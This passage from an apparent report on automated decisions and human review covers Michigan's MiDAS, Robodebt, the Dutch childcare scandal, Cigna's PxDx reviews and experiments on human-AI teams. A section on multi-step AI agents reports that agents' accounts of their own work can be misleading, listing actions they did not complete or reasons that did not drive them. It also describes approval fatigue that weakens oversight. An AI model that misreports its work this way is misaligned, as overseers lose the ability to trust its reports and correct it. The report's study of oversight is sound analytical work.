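The Ford School gives 93% as the system's error rate, but 85% is the better figure because it covers the full review. Neither figure is the share of people who had been paid correctly. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to get. Some reversals therefore mean only that the agency had penalised people for fraud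 it could not prove.

The cases that reached investigators may have been different from the start, so the 44% doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in the group with staff involvement partway through the review. Staff involvement had therefore not eliminated errors from this faulty method.

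Appeals did little to expose the problem. They resolved 4,955 findings, about 7% of the total, while 62,784 were never appealed. The review reversed about 34,000 of the unappealed findings that the computer had made alone. An agency that assumed unappealed findings were correct would have thought it was right more than nine times in ten. The outcomes of appeals were more informative than their number. In February 2016 the state's auditor general reported fraud in 8% of appealed claims, according to Bridge Michigan.

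Correcting the harm took much longer than the 22 months in which it occurred. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In October 2022, the state announced a further $20 million to settle a class action alleging that the false accusations had led to the seizure of people's property without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval 15 months later, more than eight years after the last automatic finding.

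### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's government made a similar error on a larger scale. The scheme known as Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid social security benefits. Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which the income a recipient had declared differed from what employers had reported to the tax office. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department moved most of this work online, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. These details come from the report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, as quoted in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

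If a recipient did not reply, or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the income evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then calculated the benefit as though the person had earned that amount each fortnight, although the law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income.

For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights with no earnings. The system would assign her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (an invented rate), the system would find an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight and a debt of A$5,850 before any penalty, although she owed nothing.

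Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many benefit recipients have varying earnings because their work is casual, part-time or intermittent, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) notes. The system treated steady earnings as the norm, but varying earnings were common among the people the scheme targeted.

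The department had evidence of this before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Government lawyers also warned that such debts might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and the result of the 2014 analysis did not reach everyone who approved the scheme.

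Outside scrutiny also failed. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that it raised accurate debts based on the available information. But that information was the problem, so reviews need to check both that software follows its rules and that the rules suit the people they apply to.

The scheme relied on recipients to disprove their debts. They might need evidence of earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. Some who did log on confirmed that their annual income was correct without being warned that the system would average it and raise a debt. By 27 January 2017, the online system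 had used averaging to raise debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who went through it.

The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not understand how the department had arrived at its figure, even though the arithmetic could be done on a pocket calculator. Even a simple system can be hard to contest if the organisation won't explain it.

Some people nevertheless appealed to a tribunal, whose members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those individual cases but continued averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. A successful challenge protects other people only if the organisation changes its system.

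The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These figures count people, not debts, and one person could have several debts. The government has also referred to more than 500,000 victims, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, but the court's figure is more clearly defined. Not all of the debts came from solely automated decisions, because staff handled an early version of the scheme manually, using the same income data.

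In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its recommendations included a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision and a plain-language explanation of how the process works (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). It also recommended that departments make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body that could audit automated systems.

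The government promised in 2020 to refund the money and cancel the debts, and it settled the first class action for A$112 million. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, which provides a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal and administration costs could bring the second settlement's total to A$548.5 million.

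Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), most people who had repaid false debts could choose a fixed payment of between A$750 and A$1,750. Others could claim for individual losses, including up to A$50,000 for personal injury or psychiatric illness. The notice also provides for people close to someone who died, if a debt materially contributed to the death. The scheme administrator expects to begin paying individual claims in mid-2028.

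### How far these cases apply to machine learning

The central fault in both schemes was spreading a total evenly over time, which is simple arithmetic, not machine learning. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer as saying that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

A machine-learning system that accuses people automatically has the same process problems. It will repeat its faults, and recipients who never open the letter still won't respond. It can also misuse data in the same way, for example by learning from annual income when the decision depends on fortnightly income.

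The error rates do not carry over to trained models. Developers normally test a model on past cases held out of its training, and an error as large as Michigan's should show up if they have the right answers for those cases. But if Michigan had trained a model on its own fraud findings from 2013 to 2015, the model would have learned to accuse the same kinds of people and would have scored well when tested against those findings.

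Machine-learning faults can also be harder to find. Anyone who reads the averaging rule can see what is wrong with it, and the ICO expects reviewers to identify and correct mistakes relatively easily in systems with a few explicit rules. A trained model may have no single line to correct. Its errors may affect only people with a certain combination of circumstances, which makes it difficult to work out who was harmed.

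An accurate model can still make mostly false accusations if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A model detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, which is 495 people. It is right about 95% of all claims, but 85% of the people it accuses are innocent (495 of 585). The resemblance to Michigan's figure is a coincidence, since the published reviews do not say how many claims MiDAS checked in total. A supplier's claim of 95% accuracy therefore does not show that a fraud model can safely impose penalties.

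### What full automation does well

Software gives two applicants with the same recorded facts the same result. The result does not depend on which officer opens the file, whether that officer dislikes the applicant's accent, or how many cases the officer has already handled that day. A model that learned from biased decisions can still be unfair, but it will be unfair consistently, so an organisation can measure this by running test cases through it.

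Automation is also fast, which is valuable when people need money. Since late 2022, Social Security Scotland, the Scottish benefits agency, has automatically paid two Best Start Grants, one for early learning and one for starting school, to eligible families who already receive Scottish Child Payment. The agency already holds most of the information it needs, so parents don't have to know that the grants exist or fill in a form, whereas Robodebt required people to act to avoid losing money. A mistake is also likely to do less harm here, because a family that the system misses can still apply.

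Another advantage is that software can record every decision. Binns and Gallo expect organisations to also record challenges and their outcomes, to amend a system if challenges regularly change its decisions, and to suspend it if necessary when mistakes are grave or frequent. Good records let an organisation help people who never complained. Michigan could review tens of thousands of findings that nobody had appealed, and Australia could refund people who had paid without protest.

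An organisation can easily correct every affected decision at once only if it can calculate the right answers from data it already has. The lender that misread its rule on part-time earnings could fix the software and rerun the 1,000 refusals overnight. Michigan could not do this because its records did not show which weeks people had worked, so its staff had to review the cases and ask employers. The Federal Court described the Australian effort to identify the false debts as a huge programme. Both governments also used their faulty methods for years before abandoning them.

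### Signs that full automation is the riskier option

The strongest sign of risk is that a wrong decision would cause harm that a later correction could not undo. A refund returns the money a debt collector took, but does not restore a tenancy the person lost in the meantime. Decisions to take away income or accuse people of wrongdoing are more dangerous in this respect than decisions to award something, even if the sums are the same.

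Unusual cases are another sign of risk. Before it automates, an organisation can read a sample of recent files and count the people whose decisions depended on something the system would not record, such as a late wage payment or a relative's illness. The sample has to come from the people the system will decide about, because irregular earnings, for example, may be uncommon among all workers but normal among people who claim benefits.

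Accurate data is still poor data if it doesn't measure what the decision depends on. The tax office's annual income figures may have been good enough for calculating tax, but they could not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. An organisation should check that each item of data covers the same period as the rule it is used for, and that both define terms such as "income" or "household" in the same way. It should also check how old the data is, because the only warning a person gets may go to the wrong house if their address was recorded five years ago.

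Finally, full automation is riskier if affected people are unlikely to appeal, for example because they are ill, in debt, unused to online forms or afraid of the organisation. The organisation can run a pilot to measure how many people respond. If 60% do not reply to a letter asking them to correct their details, it cannot treat silence as confirmation that the details are right, and it should not rely on appeals to find its mistakes.

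These signs matter more when they occur together. A shop that wrongly refuses discount vouchers because of bad data will hear from annoyed customers and can send the vouchers the next day. A benefits agency with equally bad data may hear nothing from the people whose payments it stops, and they may have fallen behind with their rent by the time it discovers the error.

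## Identifying the risks of decisions that a person reviews

A reviewer may catch a system's mistake before it harms anyone, a safeguard that full automation lacks. But an organisation that relies on its reviewers to find errors may stop looking for them itself.

### Following a system that is usually right

Automation bias takes two forms. A caseworker may cut someone's benefit because the system recommends it, even though a payslip in the file shows lower earnings. Or she may miss a disability supplement the claimant should have received because the system does not flag it.

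Even a conscientious reviewer can become less alert when the system is usually right. Suppose a lender's system is wrong in 4% of cases and a loan officer decides 25 cases a day. On an average day she sees one wrong recommendation and 24 right ones, so most of her checks only confirm that the system was right. If the developers halve the error rate, she sees a wrong recommendation every second day on average and has even less reason to stay alert. Applicants may still be better off overall, but the officer will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

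The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in, which she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who use AI systems for a long time lose some of the skills they need to supervise them. A benefits office that has worked from AI recommendations for five years may have few staff who can still assess a claim from scratch.

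People are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. An officer who reads "refuse" and then opens the file tends to notice an applicant's missed payments before the reason for them.

### Scores that reviewers cannot interpret

Even an alert reviewer can't find the mistake in a score if the system gives her nothing else. She can only accept the score, or ignore it and decide for herself. The ICO warns that reviewers may struggle to identify, understand or fix the errors of machine-learning systems.

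An unexplained score can also change how a reviewer interprets the rest of a case. A caseworker who knows only that a claim is "high risk" may start looking for problems and treat a missing receipt as confirmation. This bias is especially dangerous when the penalties for small errors are severe, as they were in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, which learned from past cases, to score applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

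An official could not tell whether a family's score came from a discrepancy in its childcare hours or from the parents' nationality, so she could not discount the score if nationality was the cause and could only search the paperwork.

A review was likely to find a problem, because many families have gaps in their records. For years, the tax administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A family that had received €9,000 and lacked proof of a €300 payment could owe the entire €9,000. Officials found these gaps only in the families they examined, so their reviews could make a discriminatory model look accurate.

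The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the administration's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. The administration had also kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted, and still held them for 1.4 million people in 2018. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), concluded that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government, which resigned in January 2021.

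It is unclear how much of the harm began with the model. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and then pursued the parents who used them, and the severe repayment rule applied regardless of how a family had come under suspicion. The case is still strong evidence against relying on a human check in similar conditions, because officials did not know the reason for each score and the administration's interpretation of the law gave them little room to ask for less than full repayment. The country's highest administrative court also interpreted the law strictly until October 2019.

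### Seconds per case: Cigna's PxDx reviews

A reviewer who has to decide 140 cases in a seven-hour day has three minutes for each. If the documents for a case take ten minutes to read, she cannot read them all, however conscientious she is. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna may have had far less time per case.

Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for certain tests and treatments after patients have received them. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, a doctor who can sign a denial. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending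 an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna (2023) replied in a press release that the process used simple software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and covered only about 50 low-cost procedures. It defended the process in more detail on its website, and again in court.

| Point in dispute | ProPublica's account | Cigna's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time per denial | 1.2 seconds on average | That figure is inaccurate |
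| What the doctors reviewed | No patient files; they signed denials in batches | The procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim |
| Purpose | To turn down claims cheaply, including some that Cigna used to pay | To speed up payment of routine claims |
| Effect on patients | Unexpected bills, often for a few hundred dollars | No denial of care; most patients pay nothing extra |

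At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, the work of about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna's monthly scorecards, which ProPublica also saw, listed 121,000 denials by one medical director in January and February 2022. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputed the average but did not offer a different one. The report is a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. Even by Cigna's own account, the doctors looked mainly at the codes and the policy that the software had already compared. They could confirm that the codes did not match, but a patient's medical history might show why the test was necessary.

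Cigna says on its website that it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to this review. That figure is relevant to whether PxDx speeds up payment, but neither it nor ProPublica's reporting shows how many of the other 6% Cigna should have paid. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, told reporters that PxDx only identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Cigna also says that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and receive automatic payment, which suggests that some denials reflect how a doctor filled in the form rather than whether the patient needed the test.

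ProPublica reported that Cigna denied a claim by Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

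Cost probably explains why the review was so brief. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims without examining them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. A full review of each claim would probably have cost more than it saved. The alternative to quick sign-off was therefore automatic payment, which would have been better for these patients, at least in the short term. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and can help to hold down premiums.

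Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected their claim for benefits but let some of them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributed this partly to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

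The judge has not ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate. Under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August, one of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides would finish arguing that request in March 2027. The court had already scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers are sharing evidence between the two cases.

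### Fear of blame and blurred responsibility

Even reviewers with enough time may agree with a system because disagreeing is risky for them. Suppose a system recommends refusing a loan and the officer approves it. If the borrower stops paying, the officer's manager may ask why she ignored the warning. If she refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody at the lender will find out. Following the recommendation is therefore safest for her, particularly if the lender requires a written justification only when she departs from it.

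From 2014, Poland's labour offices used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) lists reasons including lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. A low override rate might also mean that the software was usually right, so the rate is less informative than the reasons.

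Shared decisions can also leave nobody clearly responsible. The reviewer may have relied on the system, the supplier may have only provided advice, and the manager may have believed that a trained member of staff had decided. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Van Terheyden could see from the doctor's signature on a Cigna denial letter who was formally responsible, but not that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

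When it is unclear whether a wrong decision came from the data, the score or the reviewer's judgement, the person affected suffers even if everyone involved acted in good faith. To contest the decision, they need to know which of these to dispute. The organisation will also struggle to correct the cause, and the next applicant may receive the same wrong decision.

### Overrides that favour some groups

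Reviewers who overrule a system may do so more often for some groups of people than for others. Suppose a system recommends refusing 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and all 200 have similar files. If officers approve 30 from the first group and 10 from the second, they have created a difference that was not in the recommendations, so an auditor who tested only the software would not find it.

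A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It made release without a money bond the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their behaviour more in response to the law. Both patterns widened the racial gap in who had to pay a bond.

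Albright could compare defendants only on what the records contained, so the judges may have seen differences that the data did not capture. Such differences would explain the gap only if they consistently counted against black defendants. The law scholar Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the same reform's initial increase in releases faded as judges returned to their old habits. The effect of a scoring system can therefore change even if nobody alters the software.

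Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that judges were more lenient when they received a lenient recommendation. Albright thinks this may be because the recommendation protected their reputation if a released defendant committed a crime. A recommendation can therefore make reviewers more lenient or more severe, depending on which choice it protects them from blame for.

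Reviewers can also fail to stop discrimination because they follow the system's recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from one of two AI systems, or with no AI. One system was a generic model that gave discriminatory recommendations, and the researchers had programmed the other to be fair.

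The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants who worked without AI made less gender-biased choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

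An experiment cannot reproduce every feature of a real job. A recruiter who uses the same tool for a year might notice that it keeps rejecting women, or might become less attentive. But the participants did this kind of work professionally, so the result is more worrying than if they had been students or members of the public. Discrimination is also hard to spot one case at a time. If a system marks women down slightly, each rejection can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions.

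Judges in Kentucky added to a disparity by departing from recommendations, while participants in the Commission's study allowed a disparity by accepting them. An organisation therefore cannot use its override rate, high or low, to judge whether its process is fair.

### More people seeing more personal data

A good review usually needs more information than the system used, so even a careful review usually involves a loss of privacy. The ICO expects someone reviewing a contested automated decision to assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person provides.

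For example, software deciding on a hardship grant might need only an applicant's income, rent and savings. A caseworker might ask for three months of bank statements, which can reveal a payment to a fertility clinic, a donation to a mosque or a transfer to a divorce lawyer. If a colleague covers her cases while she is on holiday and a supervisor checks a sample, three people may see these details. Her notes may also stay on the file long after the decision.

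Human review also introduces a kind of bias that the software could not have. The caseworker now knows the applicant's religion and may recognise her name or address. In a small town, the applicant may be a neighbour. Some people will not apply if they know local staff will read their statements, and the organisation's records won't show who they are.

### Whether human oversight policies work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, since officials can answer objections by pointing to the human reviewer.

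Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that doing so is appropriate and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to scrutinise this case before anyone approves the system. If caseworkers cannot detect the system's errors in a trial, their presence would no longer count as a reason to allow it.

Most later researchers accept that oversight often fails and ask what would make it effective. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), write that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act well, and intentions that fit the role. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased and proposes institutions to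 check them.

The disagreement depends largely on why oversight fails. If reviewers lack time, information and authority, organisations can provide them, but better working conditions will help less if people cannot stay alert for rare errors. PxDx is weak evidence for the second explanation, because nobody could review a case properly in 1.2 seconds. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is stronger evidence for Green's view, because its participants were professionals and still followed discriminatory advice.

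An organisation can follow Green's proposal without deciding whether people in general can catch an AI system's errors, because it can run a trial to find out whether its own reviewers catch its own system's errors. His objection still matters for any organisation that adds a reviewer to make an inaccurate system acceptable, because that organisation has accepted a worse system in exchange for a check it hasn't tested.

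### Reviewing AI agents that take many steps

With an ordinary scoring model, a reviewer has one output to check. A caseworker who receives an AI agent's recommendation also relies on every search, document and message that led to it.

Suppose an agent takes 12 steps to prepare a benefit claim and gets each step right 98% of the time. If errors occur independently, about 22% of claims will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^12). Some of those errors won't matter. But if the agent opened last year's tenancy agreement at the third step, everything it wrote afterwards may be based on the wrong rent and still be consistent and well argued.

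Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current agents make oversight harder in several ways. Agents produce plans, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They also often ask for permission to continue, and users who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. An agent's account of its own work can also be misleading, because it may include actions the agent did not complete or reasons that did not drive what it did.

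According to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers take shortcuts when they supervise agents. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A caseworker could easily take a similar shortcut by reading the agent's summary instead of the documents. Her review would then depend on the agent having noticed the problems she is supposed to find.

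Some developers of AI agents also use people's responses to train later versions. If tired reviewers approve poor work, training may reinforce it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop. It would affect people whose cases the original reviewers never saw.

The position paper takes much of its evidence on agents from programming and from users' own reports, not from decisions about benefits or loans. A programmer can often run the code to see if it works, while a caseworker may never learn that she refused the wrong person. Supervising an agent may therefore be harder in casework than in programming, the job researchers have studied most. However, an organisation could make the caseworker's job much easier by limiting the agent to a fixed sequence of steps and linking each statement in its summary to the original document.

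### What a reviewer can add

Reviewers can still be useful because they often have information that the system lacks. A caseworker may know that a local factory closed last month, that a particular employer always sends its payslips late, or that two claimants at one address live in separate flats. A developer could add some of these facts to the system, but couldn't add all of them in advance.

A reviewer can also ask questions, as the loan officer did when he rang the applicant about her missed payments. The call gave him information that wasn't in any database, and it let her explain herself before the decision rather than on appeal. People may value this even if the decision still goes against them.

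Reviewers can show mercy where the rules allow it. They can excuse a claimant who missed a deadline because her son was in hospital, even though she broke the same rule as someone who forgot. Software can make an exception for hospital stays if a designer thought of it, but a person can recognise a good reason that no one has listed. However, reviewers may find some people's reasons more sympathetic than others', as the Kentucky research suggests, so an organisation that allows discretion has to watch for uneven treatment.

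Reviewers can sometimes stop an AI error from affecting a decision when the error is obvious in context. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to advise staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect, and for a time a technical fault made it show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score was badly wrong.

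Allegheny's staff could compare the score with what a caller had told them and with the family's records, whereas the Dutch officials knew that an application was high risk but could not find out why. Experiments have directly measured how often reviewers improve on a system's accuracy.

### Signs that human review is the riskier option

The clearest warning sign is that reviewers cannot realistically disagree with the system. An organisation can check whether they have enough time by multiplying the number of cases by the time needed to read one properly. If the cases need 3,000 hours a year and the organisation has allowed 500, most people will not receive a real review, even if the procedure requires one. The same is true if reviewers see only the system's output, or need a supervisor's permission to depart from it but not to follow it.

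Review is also riskier when a delay would do serious harm. Suppose a grants office receives 200 applications a week and its staff can decide 150. After ten weeks, 500 people are waiting, and a new applicant will wait more than three weeks for a decision. If the grants are for food or emergency accommodation, automatic approvals that are occasionally too generous may do less harm than careful decisions that come too late.

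When a decision has clear rules and reliable data, a reviewer would have little to add but could still make mistakes. For example, if a travel pass is available to everyone over 66 and the organisation holds verified dates of birth, a person checking each application can't improve on the calculation but can mistype a date or lose a form. The reviewer may also see addresses and photographs that the decision doesn't require.

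Giving reviewers wide discretion is more dangerous if nobody compares how they treat different groups. The organisation should be particularly cautious if its past decisions showed unexplained differences between offices or ethnic groups, because the same staff will now decide when to override the system.

Finally, an organisation should worry if its case for using a system depends on the reviewer. If managers accept a fraud model that wrongly accuses one person in five because "a person always checks", they should know how many of those false accusations the reviewers catch. Otherwise, people who are wrongly accused are relying on a safeguard that may not exist, and their word may count for less because a member of staff appears to have confirmed the accusation.

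## What experiments have found about people, AI systems and the two together

Researchers can measure how well people decide alone, how well an AI system decides alone, and how well people decide with the system's advice. An organisation choosing between full automation and decision support needs all three results. If it compares only unaided staff with staff who use the system, it learns whether the system helps them, but not whether they decide better with it than the system does alone.

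### The average result of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed, and that met their other criteria. The experiments produced 370 results, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

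Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the researchers converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by how widely individual scores typically spread around the average. If reviewers with AI advice averaged 70 correct answers out of 100, and scores typically spread by 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean that whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, averaged about 72.3.

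| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Together against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |

On average, AI advice clearly helped people, but people with advice did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The figure of 0.64 for the benefit of advice may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

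About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a lender does when approving or refusing a loan. In creation tasks, such as writing text or code, people and AI together seemed to do better than either alone, but there were only 34 results and the interval includes zero. A caseworker might therefore gain more from AI when drafting a letter than when deciding what it should say.

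The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one office, because nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between experiments, not chance. It also doesn't measure what a lender gains or loses by adding a reviewer to an automatic process, because it compares teams with the better of the person and the AI working alone, and in some experiments that was the person. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *Humans and AI* (2024), instead compared teams with AI alone, reporting that teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own".

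### Which of the two was better alone

In the experiments, a person and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37), but better than either alone when the person was better (g = +0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66).

One team ran the same experiment, with equally accurate AI, on two of its tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
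|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Participants who were poor at spotting fake reviews overruled the AI in the wrong cases, which made them four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. The same loss across 10,000 decisions about people would mean 400 more errors. Participants who were good at identifying birds corrected the AI and also took useful advice from it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, a hypothesis the experiments did not test directly.

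Organisations tend to buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff. The experiments suggest that, when it is, a reviewer who looks at every case will usually lower the average accuracy. But an officer who is less accurate overall may still be better at certain cases, such as the fisherman with two large payments a year.

An organisation could give those cases to the officer and leave the others to the system, but only three experiments have tested dividing the work in advance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input. The average gain in the three experiments was g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the method works.

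Showing participants an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average. The ICO's advice to give reviewers more input when confidence is low is consistent with this, because it concerns which cases people should review, not what they see on the screen.

### Whether reviewers could learn from their mistakes

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the discouraging average result is partly due to how researchers designed the experiments. In the typical study, participants attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

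Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after they had decided. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the pooled results to see whether those 10 studies differed from the rest.

| What participants received | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
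| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The first two rows cover all the results, and the last two cover only those in which the AI explained its output. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, but the interval includes zero, so these studies don't establish that people and AI then do better together.

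One plausible reading is that an explanation makes a recommendation more persuasive whether or not it is right, and that people learn to tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if they see the outcomes. But the analysis is correlational, because no experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. If researchers gave feedback mostly on tasks that people are good at, for example, feedback would appear to help even if it did nothing. The direction of the effect held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor that Vaccaro's team had examined, but this doesn't rule out factors nobody recorded. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback also come from only four studies.

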